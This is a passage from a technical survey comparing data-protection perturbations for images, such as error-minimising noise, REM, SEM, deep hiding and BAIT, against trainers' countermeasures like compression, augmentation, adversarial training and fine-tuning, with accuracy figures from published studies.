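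A trainer can filter individual pictures by looking for those whose loss falls unusually low during training. Existing countermeasures already rely on this sign, according to *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets* (Dang, Sura and Xiong, 2026). Detection harms the owner mainly when the trainer then purifies the flagged pictures instead of discarding them.

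Zhu and colleagues also turned their test into a countermeasure. They reasoned that protection would stop working as a shortcut if a simple network could not learn it. They combined strong augmentation, including random colour changes and greyscale, with a little noise designed to confuse a two-layer network. This restored accuracy to 88.01% for error-minimising noise, 89.00% for neural tangent attacks and 80.20% for autoregressive noise. It was less effective against untargeted adversarial perturbations, reaching 61.19% compared with 84.36% for compression.

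### Perturbations designed to survive processing

Meng and colleagues responded with deep hiding, which conceals a second picture inside each protected one. They reason that a model should still recognise a large shape after processing that destroys fine texture. For each class, an image generator produces pictures that share an outline, such as that of a desk, and a second network blends them into the owner's photographs while keeping each change within 8 levels. A model trained on snake photographs containing a hidden desk then learns to detect the desk. The class-wise version hides the same picture in every photograph of a class, while the sample-wise version keeps the outline but varies the texture.

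On CIFAR-10, the class-wise version held accuracy to 10.32% after greyscale conversion and 17.31% after bit-depth reduction. JPEG compression raised it to 78.96% at quality 50 and 83.98% at quality 10, and AVATAR raised it to 87.38%. Meng and colleagues emphasise the average accuracy over 14 training conditions, which was 33.01% for their method and 39.20% for the next best. That average overstates the protection every method gives, because a trainer can try several treatments and keep the one that works.

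Deep hiding did much better on larger pictures. On 100 ImageNet classes, JPEG at quality 10 raised accuracy only to 25.12%, compared with 56.83% for unprotected pictures compressed the same way. A JPEG block is always 8 × 8 pixels, so it covers 1/16 of a CIFAR-10 picture but only 1/784 of a 224 × 224 picture. A hidden desk therefore spreads over many more blocks in the larger picture, and its outline probably survives the rounding in each of them. This is the most encouraging result for people who publish photographs at a normal size, but Meng and colleagues tested AVATAR only on CIFAR-10.

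The sample-wise version is harder to extract from leaked originals but protects less reliably. On CIFAR-10, a vision transformer reached 65.70% without any countermeasure.

*Leveraging Imperfect Restoration for Data Availability Attack* (2024) starts from CUDA, whose class-specific blurs resist many countermeasures but visibly damage the pictures. The new method, imperfect restoration poisoning, exploits the fact that software never restores blurred pictures perfectly, and aims for better image quality with strong protection. It outperformed eight earlier methods in tests that included five countermeasures, but all five already existed, so the tests do not show how well it would work against a trainer who had studied it.

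KBS (2025) places its shortcut in chosen image frequencies, so that filtering cannot remove it without removing detail whose loss viewers would notice. Zhang and colleagues class KBS and deep hiding as resistant to transformations such as filtering, but they class only imperfect restoration poisoning as resistant to purification.

ARMOR, which appeared in a journal in 2026, is designed for augmentation. Gong and colleagues keep the alternating loop of error-minimising noise but apply an augmentation A to the picture before computing the surrogate's loss:

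minimise over θ the average of [ the minimum over δᵢ of L(F(A(xᵢ + δᵢ); θ), yᵢ) ].

The protector cannot know which augmentation the trainer will use, so for each class in every round, ARMOR picks the one whose training gradient is closest in direction to the gradient without augmentation. It also adds a component to the surrogate that compares distant parts of an image, because augmentation makes networks rely on more than small local details.

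Without strong augmentation, ResNet-18 reached 12.85% accuracy on CIFAR-10 protected by ARMOR, compared with 25.08% for error-minimising noise. With augmentation, Gong and colleagues report accuracies up to 60% lower than with earlier methods, but some of those methods performed unusually badly in their experiments. Class-targeted adversarial examples left accuracy on CIFAR-100 at 64.00% even without strong augmentation, whereas Fowl and colleagues had originally reduced it to 3.49% with the same method. ARMOR's advantage over a well-tuned competitor is therefore probably smaller than 60%.

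### Augmentation chosen to break the protection

In October 2026, Dang, Sura and Xiong proposed searching for the augmentations that most disturb the shortcut, whereas DeepAA searches for those that help a model learn. They first train a surrogate on the protected data until it relies on the perturbations. They then freeze it and adjust a mix of up to 18 operations, such as rotation, blur and colour changes, to maximise the surrogate's loss. Two penalties keep the altered pictures close to the originals. The trainer's real model learns from the altered pictures, and for the first 50 of 200 epochs it uses only the hardest of several versions of each picture.

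They tried the method on error-minimising noise, autoregressive noise, class-targeted adversarial examples, neural tangent attacks, self-ensemble protection and DeepConfuse. All the tests used fully protected CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8 levels. The table compares it with a random choice from the same operations and with UEraser, a countermeasure from 2023 that uses three fixed augmentations and also trains on the hardest versions. The accuracies are for ResNet-18:

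| Protection | Gradient search | Random choice | UEraser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising noise | 80.00% | 77.29% | 83.88% |
| Class-targeted adversarial examples | 80.00% | 77.29% | 88.39% |
| Self-ensemble protection | 78.06% | 70.76% | 89.74% |
| DeepConfuse | 70.34% | 90.44% | 89.66% |
| Neural tangent attack | 54.95% | 80.28% | 90.21% |
| Autoregressive noise | 22.10% | 48.01% | 89.36% |

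The older UEraser did better than the new method against all six attacks. Part of the gap is explained by how Dang, Sura and Xiong ran the search: they used only error-minimising noise and reused the result for the other attacks. When they repeated the search on neural tangent attacks, accuracy rose from 54.95% to 85.88%, still below UEraser's 90.21%. The first two rows have the same figures for two very different kinds of noise, which may be a copying error.

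They argue that a protector could not easily prepare for the search, because it would shift to whichever operations still work, but they have not tested this. For now, UEraser is the more demanding test for a protected dataset, if the tester runs it properly. Against error-minimising noise, it restored 83.88% here and 86.37% in Zhu and colleagues' experiments, but only 45.52% in Meng and colleagues' experiments.

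### What each family withstands

How effective a method appears depends heavily on whether it is tested against ordinary processing or deliberate countermeasures. The table below is based on Meng and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10. The first column of figures gives the highest accuracy under three common augmentations (Cutout, CutMix and Mixup), and the second gives the highest accuracy under any treatment they tried, including adversarial training.

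| Protection | Common augmentation | Best countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising noise | 16.82% | 90.95% (AVATAR) |
| REM | 29.42% | 88.49% (AVATAR) |
| Class-targeted adversarial examples | 40.46% | 90.71% (AVATAR) |
| LSP | 26.99% | 87.99% (linear projection) |
| Autoregressive noise | 13.30% | 93.16% (UEraser) |
| One-pixel shortcut | 89.73% | 89.73% (Cutout) |
| Deep hiding, class-wise | 10.81% | 87.38% (AVATAR) |

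Owners can expect error-minimising noise to survive light JPEG compression, but strong automatic augmentation is a danger. Huang and colleagues measured 58.51% with Mixup, and Gong and colleagues' results with DeepAA are also far above the 16.82% in the table. ARMOR is a reasonable choice where such augmentation is likely. A trainer who knows about the noise can remove most of it just by converting the pictures to greyscale.

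Re-encoding is the main risk to adversarial perturbations. Greyscale conversion hardly affects them, but a platform that compresses uploads heavily could remove them unintentionally. Self-ensemble protection lost much of its effect even at quality 80, a routine compression setting. Before choosing this family of methods, an owner should upload a few protected pictures to the platform, download them and check whether the protection still works.

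Shortcut patterns differ in which kinds of processing they withstand. LSP withstands moderate compression better than every other method compared except the one-pixel shortcut, but greyscale conversion or linear projection defeats it. Autoregressive noise holds up well under common augmentation but fails under JPEG compression at quality 50. The one-pixel shortcut fails against Cutout, which many trainers use by default. For photographs of normal size, deep hiding has the best results against ordinary processing.

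None of the three families protects small images from an informed trainer. For every method in the table, at least one countermeasure restored accuracy to 87% or more, and the trainer only has to find one that works. An owner can reasonably claim that these methods hinder scrapers who train on whatever they download, but not that they will stop someone who has noticed the protection and wants the data.

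## Adversarial training and noise built to survive it

Compression and purification change the pictures before training. Adversarial training changes how the model learns from them, so that it cannot rely on a small perturbation. The trainer solves a min-max problem:

minimise over θ the average of [ the maximum over μᵢ of L(F(xᵢ + δᵢ + μᵢ; θ), yᵢ) ], with ‖μᵢ‖ ≤ r.

Here xᵢ + δᵢ is a protected picture, and μᵢ is a further change that the trainer recomputes at every step to maximise the current model's loss. The trainer's radius r limits μᵢ just as the budget ε limits the protector's δᵢ. The model therefore has to classify correctly every picture in the ball of radius r around the protected one.

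Suppose a shortcut raises certain brightness values by 8 levels in cat pictures and lowers them by 8 in dog pictures. With a radius of 8, the trainer can erase both patterns, so the model gains nothing by relying on them. With a radius of 4, half of each pattern remains and the model can still use it. Ears and whiskers change brightness by dozens of levels, so neither radius is large enough to erase them.

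### A bound on the harm

Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, turned this intuition into a theorem. If no perturbation is larger than r, then μᵢ = −δᵢ is one of the changes open to the trainer, and it restores the original picture. The worst change is at least as bad as that one, so

loss on the original pictures ≤ adversarial loss on the protected pictures.

A trainer who makes the right-hand side small also makes the left-hand side small, without seeing any of the original pictures. The bound holds for any classifier and any method of computing the noise. It requires correct labels and a radius at least as large as the budget, with both measured in the same way. It applies to the whole population of pictures, so the model still has to generalise from the training set. The theorem does not guarantee that the adversarial loss can be made small, and some later methods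 exploit this.

A made-up dataset with two classes, +1 and −1, illustrates the mechanism. Each item has one strong feature centred on its class value and many weak features centred on a hundredth of that value. An ordinary classifier also uses the weak features, because together they are informative. A protector with a budget of 0.02 can shift every weak feature from 0.01 to −0.01, making it point to the wrong class, but can barely affect the strong feature. The best adversarially trained linear classifier relies only on the strong feature and recovers most of the lost accuracy.

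In 2021, Tao and colleagues tested six attacks on CIFAR-10, including DeepConfuse and class-targeted adversarial perturbations. The perturbation budget and the adversarial training radius were both about 8 levels. A ResNet-18's accuracy was between 9.40% and 61.35% with ordinary training, and between 82.84% and 86.74% with adversarial training. Adversarial training on clean pictures gave 85.18%, so the perturbations did almost no further harm. Two other groups, Huang and colleagues and Fowl and colleagues, had already seen similar recoveries, but each had tested only its own noise. According to Li and colleagues, the consensus became that a perturbation can hardly harm an adversarially trained model if the training radius is at least as large as the perturbation budget.

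The trainer does not need to know the perturbation budget exactly. Against perturbations with an L2 budget of 0.5, the best radius was about 0.25 for sample-wise noise and 0.4 for class-wise noise, and a larger radius reduced accuracy only slightly.

The shape of the perturbation ball can matter more than its size. In one test, each picture joined a handwritten digit to a CIFAR-10 photograph, and ordinary models relied only on the digit. Adversarial training with the same limit for every pixel did not help. Tao and colleagues then allowed any change to the digit and none to the photograph. Their models scored 89% to 91% when the digits were random, whereas ordinary models scored 49%, about chance for two classes. A trainer who knows where a shortcut is can therefore target it with adversarial training.

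The bound concerns accuracy on ordinary images. In a later paper, Tao, Feng and colleagues describe perturbations that instead reduce a model's accuracy on adversarial inputs. Conventional adversarial training can fail against these perturbations.

### What it costs the trainer

Finding the worst change takes several passes through the network. With seven steps per picture, each training step needs about eight passes instead of one, and with ten steps it needs eleven. The trainer also loses accuracy, even on clean data. Fu, He and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Unlearnable Examples*, measured this loss for a ResNet-18 trained on unprotected pictures:

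| Trainer's radius | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet, 100 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 94.66% | 76.27% | 80.66% |
| 2 levels | 92.37% | 68.91% | 72.52% |
| 4 levels | 89.51% | 64.50% | 66.62% |
| 8 levels | 84.79% | 58.27% | 53.12% |

Fowl and colleagues quote figures showing that adversarial training cut a ResNet-50's accuracy on the full ImageNet from 76.13% to 47.91%, a loss of more than a third. Those figures are at least five years old, and the loss depends on the training recipe. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations limited to 8 levels, Tao and colleagues measured a loss of about 9 points with the conventional recipe, 7 with a variant called FAT and 13 with another called GAIRAT.

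Conventional adversarial training has not come to lose less accuracy. In January 2026, Liu and colleagues, who also developed PIL, used it at 8 levels and measured 80.59% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10, 11 points below their figure for ordinary training. But they used a small network and a standard method, so their result is weak evidence of what a well-funded trainer could achieve on ImageNet now, and a protector should not count on a loss of 28 points.

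Some claims of resistance to adversarial training count accuracy that such training would lose even on clean data as an effect of the noise. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* reports 74.5% accuracy under adversarial training, 21.5 points below ordinary training on the original data, but part of that gap would exist without any protection. For PIL, Liu and colleagues report that adversarial training at a radius of 8 reached 79.25% on protected pictures and 80.59% on clean ones, so the noise accounted for only 1.3 points. The trainer did best at a radius of 4, with 83.36%.

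### Robust error-minimising noise

Error-minimising noise lowers the loss on the protected picture but not on the pictures around it. Fu and colleagues found that adversarial training could still raise the loss in that region, so the model still had something to learn. They therefore minimised the loss that an adversarial trainer would face:

minimise over θ the average of [ the minimum over δᵢ of [ the maximum over μᵢ of L(F(xᵢ + δᵢ + μᵢ; θ), yᵢ) ] ], with ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε and ‖μᵢ‖ ≤ r′.

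F is the surrogate again, and r′ is the radius that the protector expects the trainer to use. Three nested loops solve this min-min-max problem and produce robust error-minimising noise, or REM. For CIFAR-10 they work as follows:

1. The inner loop holds the surrogate and the noise fixed and takes ten steps uphill to find the worst change μᵢ.
2. The middle loop moves the noise one step downhill at that worst point, then calls the inner loop again. It repeats this ten times.
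3. The outer loop computes a fresh μᵢ and trains the surrogate for one step on pictures with both changes. It runs for 5,000 batches.

The protector then freezes the surrogate and uses it to compute the final noise for every picture. In the middle loop, each step averages over five randomly cropped and flipped copies. Without this averaging, a trainer with a radius of 4 recovered 89.41% accuracy instead of 48.16%.

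This takes about 550 passes through the surrogate for each step of the surrogate's training. REM took 22.6 hours for CIFAR-10, while error-minimising noise took 0.4 hours.

The protector has to choose r′ smaller than ε, because otherwise μᵢ can cancel δᵢ and the worst loss cannot fall below the loss on the original picture. This is Tao and colleagues' bound seen from the protector's side.

The table shows the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 as the trainer's radius grows. The protector's budget is always 8 levels.

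| Trainer's radius | Error-minimising | Class-targeted adversarial | REM, r′ = 2 | REM, r′ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.20% | 22.51% | 20.60% | 27.09% |
| 1 level | 22.08% | 92.16% | 22.60% | 28.21% |
| 2 levels | 71.43% | 90.53% | 25.41% | 30.69% |
| 3 levels | 87.71% | 89.55% | 46.18% | 35.80% |
| 4 levels | 88.62% | 88.02% | 75.14% | 48.16% |

Adversarial perturbations lose their effect under adversarial training with a radius of one level, an eighth of the perturbations' budget. REM is much more robust, but only while the trainer's radius stays near the one the protector planned for. Planning for a larger radius weakens the protection against ordinary training, which reaches 27.09% test accuracy on REM with r′ = 4, compared with 13.20% on plain error-minimising noise.

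Fu and colleagues never tested adversarial training with a radius larger than half the noise budget. When they doubled the budget to 16 levels, they also doubled the largest radius to 8 levels, and REM limited accuracy to 36.37% at that radius.

The trainer can also get around REM without a larger radius. A DenseNet-121 adversarially trained at a radius of 4 levels reached 81.48% accuracy on protected CIFAR-10, close to its 83.27% on clean pictures. Switching to an L2 limit also helps. When the protective noise had a budget of 16 levels, adversarial training reached 28.31% at a radius of 4 levels and 62.76% with an L2 limit of 0.39. Both limits reduced accuracy on clean pictures by about the same amount.

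### Stable noise and the role of the surrogate

REM uses worst-case changes twice, once to train the surrogate and once to compute the noise. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Stable Unlearnable Example*, removed each use in turn and trained a ResNet-18 at a radius of 4:

| Changes when training the surrogate | Changes when computing the noise | Time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| worst-case | worst-case (REM) | 22 hours | 46.72% |
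| none | worst-case | 15 hours | 88.28% |
| worst-case | none | 6 hours | 37.90% |
| worst-case | random (SEM) | 6 hours | 30.26% |

Almost all the protection comes from the surrogate's robustness. Using worst-case changes to compute the noise slows the computation and makes the noise less effective. Liu, Xu and colleagues suspect that worst-case changes are too alike, so the noise is fitted to them and fails against others. Their stable error-minimising noise, SEM, therefore replaces μᵢ in the middle loop with a random change of the same maximum size. This removes the inner loop from the noise computation, which saves time.

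SEM also worked in a small face-recognition test with ten people. It kept accuracy between 7% and 11% at every radius up to 4, close to the 10% expected by chance. But plain error-minimising noise also kept accuracy below 20% there, so a dataset of about a thousand photographs may be too small for the trainer to recover much.

### Min-max-min

Fang and colleagues completely separate computing the noise from adversarial training. Their method first computes noise that lowers the surrogate's ordinary loss, without adding a worst-case change. It then trains the surrogate adversarially on the protected pictures, hence the name min-max-min. The surrogate's objective also includes the penalty described earlier, which pushes its predictions towards random guessing.

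At a radius of 4, this noise held accuracy to 23.12% on CIFAR-10 and 31.64% on 100 ImageNet classes. The published figures are 48.16% and 41.66% for REM, and 31.92% and 37.82% for SEM. At a radius of 0, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 12.71%, so unlike REM, the method does not give up protection against ordinary trainers.

The gain is more convincing than Fang and colleagues' explanation for it. They argue that REM's surrogate is not robust, but Fu and colleagues' algorithm trains that surrogate on worst-case changes. Without the penalty, min-max-min closely resembles the method in the third row of the SEM table, which gave 37.90%. The penalty and differences in set-up may account for the rest of the improvement.

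The protection remains weak against DenseNet-121, which reached 72.42% accuracy on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100 it reached 52.25%, compared with 53.73% on clean images, so the protection had almost no effect. Using DenseNet-121 as the surrogate lowered its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 58.66% but raised ResNet-18's to 58.77%, so the protector has to guess the architecture as well as the radius.

Clean pictures in the training set also help an adversarial trainer. By the measure used earlier for mixed data, with 80% of CIFAR-10 protected, min-max-min removed all the value of the protected pictures at a radius of 2 but only 46% at a radius of 4. REM removed 14% in Fu and colleagues' experiments.

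### Entangled features

Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Is Adversarial Training Really a Silver Bullet for Mitigating Data Poisoning?*, attack the consensus directly, with a budget no larger than the trainer's radius. They do not add a shortcut. They use a surrogate that has already undergone adversarial training and average its features over each class. One version of the method pushes every picture away from the average of its own class:

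maximise ‖h(x + δ) − c‖, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where h gives the surrogate's features and c is the class average. The other version pulls the picture towards the average of the nearest different class. Either way, the classes overlap, and a model that has to be stable around every picture finds them harder to separate. The theorem still holds, but the adversarial loss stays high, so the bound guarantees the trainer less.

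With both limits at 8 levels on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by 13.31 points, as much as if the trainer had discarded 83% of the data. Wen and colleagues report that this is seven times the drop from existing methods. In experiments by Tao and by Fu, adversarially trained models reached about 85% accuracy on clean pictures, so a drop this large would still leave a model at around 70%.

Others have had mixed results with the method. At a radius of 4, *Game-Theoretic Unlearnable Example Generator* (Liu, Wang and Gao, 2024) reports 77.96% accuracy, about 12 points below clean data, while Fang and colleagues measured 89.52%, no drop. Both studies found little protection against ordinary training, with accuracies of 88.78% and 94.65% respectively. Wen and colleagues suggest combining entangled features with another perturbation to protect against both ordinary and adversarial training.

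### Protection as a game

Liu, Wang and Gao treat protection as a Stackelberg game, in which the protector moves first by publishing the pictures and the trainer responds by choosing weights. They prove that an equilibrium exists for both ordinary and adversarial training if the losses are continuous and the weights are bounded. A best perturbation therefore exists for any budget and training method, but the proof does not establish how low accuracy would fall or guarantee that an algorithm will find the perturbation.

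Their method, GUE, goes back to the protector's real aim, a high loss on clean pictures. The ordinary loss can grow without limit, which made the computation diverge. They replaced it with

the smallest value of ln(pₖ) over all wrong classes k,

where pₖ is the probability that the model gives to class k. Maximising this value raises the least likely wrong class, until all the wrong classes share the probability equally. With ten classes, it cannot exceed −ln(9) = −2.20.

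For each batch, the algorithm takes ten trial training steps to estimate how far the surrogate is from the trainer's best response. It then adjusts the surrogate and a noise generator together, raising the loss on clean pictures while keeping the surrogate close to that response. The finished generator protects a new picture in one pass. When the generator was trained on only 60% of CIFAR-10 and then used to protect the whole dataset, ordinary training reached about 20% accuracy.

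The version of GUE for adversarial trainers improved on REM at a training radius of 2 but not at 4. With both methods prepared for a radius of 4, test accuracy at a training radius of 2 was 21.19% with GUE and 30.90% with REM. At a training radius of 4, it was 52.79% with GUE and 44.91% with REM. The game is a clear way to state the problem, but its main practical benefit so far is the reusable generator.

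### Which radius each side can afford

The trainer chooses a radius after seeing the pictures, and can try several if they have some clean pictures to test on. The protector has to commit to a budget and guess the radius in advance. Zhu and colleagues found that even ordinary unlearnable examples kept working at a radius of 2, so a trainer who chooses too small a radius may conclude that adversarial training has failed, when the remedy is to try a larger one.

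A protector with a budget of 8 levels can make adversarial training at a radius of 4 unattractive, at least for the ResNets in these experiments. The trainer can respond with a radius of 8, where the bound applies and most protection methods reduce accuracy little beyond what adversarial training itself does. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 is then about 80% to 85%, or perhaps 70% if entangled features work as reported. On 100 ImageNet classes, the same radius would give about 53%, compared with 81% for ordinary training on clean pictures. The loss of accuracy is a stronger deterrent when the trainer has to tell many similar classes apart.

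Doubling the budget to 16 levels would help the protector considerably, because the trainer would need a matching radius of 16, at which Liu and colleagues measured an accuracy of only 60.15% on clean CIFAR-10. But changes of 16 levels are often visible. A photographer who accepts no more than 4 levels gets less protection, because a radius of 4 lowers the trainer's accuracy by about 5 points on CIFAR-10 and 14 on the ImageNet classes.

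The outcome therefore depends mainly on how much change viewers will accept, and invisible noise favours the trainer. The trainer can also purify the pictures instead of using adversarial training. On REM-protected CIFAR-10, purification gives a more accurate model than adversarial training on clean pictures does at a radius of 8. A protector should use REM, SEM or min-max-min to make adversarial training less effective, but still assume that an informed trainer will try other countermeasures.

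## Pretrained models, self-supervised learning and other tasks

A trainer can also weaken the protection unintentionally by training differently from the researchers who tested it. In nearly all the experiments so far, the trainer's network started from random weights and learned to predict the labels that the protector expected. Starting from random weights makes the results easy to interpret, because all of the network's accuracy must come from the protected pictures. It also takes little compute on a dataset as small as CIFAR-10.

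People who have only a few thousand labelled pictures usually download a pretrained model, often one trained on ImageNet. They give it a new last layer for their classes and continue training on their own pictures. This step, called fine-tuning, takes less computation and fewer labels than training from scratch.

### Fine-tuning on protected pictures

In March 2026, Zhihao Li and colleagues showed in *When Priors Backfire* that fine-tuning a pretrained model undoes much of the protection. They fine-tuned all layers of an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 on protected CIFAR-10. The table compares its clean test accuracy with that of a ResNet-18 trained from random weights. TUE is an error-minimising method that also targets training without labels.

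| Protection | Random weights | Pretrained weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 84.10% |
| Error-minimising noise | 16.42% | 61.82% |
| REM | 15.18% | 74.46% |
| LSP | 13.54% | 54.20% |
| GUE | 13.25% | 23.17% |
| TUE | 10.67% | 82.72% |

GUE, the game-based method, still seems to work, but a pretrained ResNet-50 reached 71.42% accuracy on pictures protected with it. On CIFAR-100, error-minimising noise had practically no effect on the pretrained ResNet-18, which reached 55.53% with the noise and 55.73% without it. The fine-tuning recipe was not particularly good, since the accuracy of 84.10% on clean CIFAR-10 is about ten points below what ResNet-18 usually reaches when trained from scratch. A trainer with a better recipe might recover more accuracy.

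To check that the pretrained weights were responsible, Li and colleagues replaced more and more pretrained layers with random ones until none were left. The more layers they replaced, the lower the accuracy after training on protected pictures. They also followed a pretrained network as it trained on error-minimising noise. Its weights moved about as far as they would on clean pictures, and its accuracy on clean test pictures rose along with its training accuracy.

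These results fit the shortcut explanation. In the earlier cats and dogs example, a faint pattern protected the pictures only if the model learned almost nothing from the shape of the ears. A pretrained network already has filters for ears and fur before it is trained on the protected pictures, so the pattern is no longer the easiest thing to learn.

A protector might try to solve this by computing the noise with a pretrained surrogate. Li and colleagues tried it with three methods, and it substantially helped only one. Accuracy was 59.84% with error-minimising noise, 82.65% with TUE and 56.08% with REM.

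### Noise strong enough to override the content

Li and colleagues' own method, BAIT, also uses a pretrained surrogate but changes what the noise has to achieve. It uses one perturbation per class. If δᵢ now stands for the perturbation of class i, the protector solves

minimise over δ the average of L(F(x + δⱼ; θ(δ)), j),

where x is a picture of class i, j is a different class, and θ(δ) is the θ that minimises the average of L(F(x + δᵢ; θ), i).

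The second line is the inner level, which imitates the trainer by fitting pictures with their own class's perturbation to their true labels. The first line is the outer level, which binds each perturbation to a label that is wrong for the picture carrying it. The algorithm repeats these steps:

1. Copy the surrogate and train the copy for one step on pictures that carry their own class's perturbation, using their true labels.
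2. Add the perturbation of another class to each picture, for example the truck perturbation to a cat. Adjust the perturbation so that the copy classifies the cat as a truck.
3. Train the surrogate itself for one step on pictures with their own class's updated perturbation and their true labels.

The protector finally publishes each picture with its true label and its own class's perturbation, so trucks carry the truck perturbation. Error-minimising noise for trucks only has to lower the loss on pictures of trucks, which a pretrained surrogate can already recognise by their wheels. BAIT's truck perturbation has to make the surrogate classify a cat as a truck, so it has to outweigh all the features the surrogate uses to recognise cats.

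The wrong class gets harder over three stages of 30 epochs each. The first stage uses the wrong class that the surrogate scores highest, such as "dog" for a cat. The second uses a random wrong class, and the third uses the one with the lowest score. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 23.68% after the first stage alone, 20.60% after two and 14.40% after all three. The same network reached 20.77% on CIFAR-100, far below the other methods but still about 20 times chance.

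BAIT also works when the trainer's network and the surrogate were pretrained on different data. With noise computed on an ImageNet-pretrained surrogate, a network pretrained on CIFAR-100 reached 20.58% accuracy on protected CIFAR-10. Three vision transformers were harder to mislead than convolutional networks. On CIFAR-10, TUE left a vision transformer with accuracy above 90%. BAIT still reduced accuracy more than the other methods, although its noise was computed on a ResNet-18.

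Ordinary JPEG compression hardly affects BAIT. The table gives the accuracy of the pretrained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at several quality settings:

| Protection | Quality 90 | Quality 50 | Quality 20 | Quality 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.64% | 80.03% | 75.64% | 73.95% |
| Error-minimising noise | 68.22% | 69.91% | 74.18% | 74.46% |
| BAIT | 15.91% | 17.12% | 27.48% | 68.08% |

At quality 10, the trainer recovers nearly all the accuracy that such heavily compressed pictures allow. A trainer doesn't need attractive pictures, so the visible damage that Li and colleagues point to at this setting matters much less than getting 68.08% accuracy instead of 15.91%.

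Published tests of BAIT cover JPEG compression, Cutout, CutMix and Mixup, but not purification or the linear projection that removes other class-wise noise. BAIT uses one perturbation per class, so leaked originals are probably a danger too. Clean pictures also help the trainer. When a tenth of CIFAR-10 was clean, accuracy rose from 14.40% to 71.88%, compared with 67.57% for fine-tuning on the clean tenth alone. BAIT removed 74% of the protected pictures' value by the measure used earlier for mixed data, while error-minimising noise removed 41%.

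### When the trainer freezes the early layers

Some trainers fine-tune only part of a network. They freeze the other layers, usually to save computation or because they have few pictures. *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations*, from May 2026, compares different choices of frozen layers in a pretrained ResNet-18, whose main part consists of four blocks. The accuracies are for protected CIFAR-10:

| Protection | Trained from scratch | Last two blocks frozen | First two blocks frozen |
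|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.40% | 93.42% | 90.54% |
| Error-minimising noise | 18.47% | 43.15% | 64.93% |
| Neural tangent attack | 11.83% | 14.57% | 67.12% |
| REM | 17.25% | 24.83% | 45.76% |
| Autoregressive noise | 13.91% | 12.41% | 79.27% |

Freezing the early blocks weakens the protection most. Li and colleagues found the same pattern when they froze one block at a time. Freezing either of the first two raised accuracy for several methods, and freezing either of the last two lowered it.

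*Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* attributes this to "semantic filtering". Early layers trained on photographs respond mainly to the broad, low-frequency structure of natural images. The perturbations are relatively strong in finer detail, so the frozen layers pass on little of them. To test this, the researchers pretrained networks with extra classifiers attached to the early layers, which forces those layers to extract features that help distinguish objects. With such a network, accuracy on error-minimising noise rose from 57.71% to 72.04%, and to 80.57% at the strongest setting.

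That result supports the explanation but does not prove it, because better early features would also make the real content easier to use. Autoregressive noise suggests a simpler reason. A network recognises this noise by learning a small filter that cancels it, and it cannot learn that filter in frozen layers.

The paper's own method, Shallow Semantic Camouflage (SSC), makes the surrogate's early layers behave like pretrained ones while the protector computes the noise. The surrogate's loss becomes

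L(F(x + δ; θ), y) + λ × ‖G(x + δ) − G_ref(x)‖²,

where G is a table of how strongly each pair of channels in the surrogate's early layers responds together, and G_ref is the same table for a frozen reference network that sees the clean picture. The constant λ sets the weight of this second term. For each batch, the protector trains the surrogate for a few steps on this loss, adjusts the noise to lower the ordinary loss, and returns the surrogate to its earlier weights. The noise therefore has to work through layers that resemble those of a pretrained network.

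SSC held CIFAR-10 accuracy to 32.96% on an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 with the first convolution and first block frozen, compared with 50.42% for REM and 65.19% for error-minimising noise. On VGG-11, accuracy with SSC was 42.17%. The network therefore still learns a good deal, though much less than with the older methods.

When the researchers also computed noise with the trainer's exact starting weights, accuracy fell to 28%, but it was 45% or higher when the trainer used other pretrained weights. A protector who tests only on the network used to make the noise could therefore overestimate the protection considerably. BAIT transferred better between sets of weights, but in those tests the trainer fine-tuned every layer. Neither paper compares BAIT with SSC.

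### Learning from pictures without labels

Many pretrained models learned without any labels. One common way is contrastive learning. The trainer makes two altered versions, or views, of each picture by randomly cropping it, changing its colours or turning it grey. The network turns each view into a list of features, and training rewards it for giving the two views of one picture similar features and views of different pictures different ones. For a view a and its partner b, a typical loss is

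−ln( e^s(a, b) / [ e^s(a, b) + the sum of e^s(a, k) over views k of other pictures ] ),

where s is a scaled measure of similarity. The loss is close to zero when a resembles b far more than it resembles anything else. To turn the result into a classifier, the trainer freezes the network and trains one linear layer on top of it, this time with labels.

Class-based noise provides little useful signal for this kind of training. A pattern shared by all cat pictures helps a network predict the label "cat", but this training doesn't use labels, and the pattern doesn't help to tell one cat picture from another. The random colour changes and greyscale conversion can also remove the noise.

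*Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks on Unsupervised Contrastive Learning* (He, Zha and Katabi, 2022) tested this with SimCLR, a widely used contrastive algorithm. On CIFAR-10 with error-minimising noise, a ResNet-18 trained with labels reached 19.9% accuracy, while SimCLR reached 91.3%, close to its 91.8% on clean pictures. With adversarial perturbations, training with labels reached 8.7% and SimCLR reached 81.5%.

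*Efficient Availability Attacks against Supervised and Contrastive Learning Simultaneously* (Wang, Zhu and Gao, 2024) also tested SimCLR. Ten methods, including error-minimising noise, LSP, autoregressive noise and REM, left its accuracy between 86% and 91%. But class-targeted adversarial perturbations reduced it to 48.4%, compared with 81.5% in the earlier test.

The results probably differ because He and colleagues trained the last layer on clean labelled pictures, whereas Wang and colleagues used the protected ones. Networks learn many useful features from adversarial perturbations, as the earlier retraining experiments showed, but a last layer trained on protected pictures connects those features to the wrong labels. A trainer who has some clean labelled pictures should therefore expect a result closer to 81.5%.

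### Noise made for contrastive learning

He et al. designed the first availability attack that works against contrastive learning. Their method, Contrastive Poisoning, keeps the alternating loop of error-minimising noise but replaces the classification loss with the contrastive one. The noise lets the network match the two views of a picture without learning what the picture shows. After training, the two views of a protected picture had nearly identical features, while those of a clean picture could be far apart.

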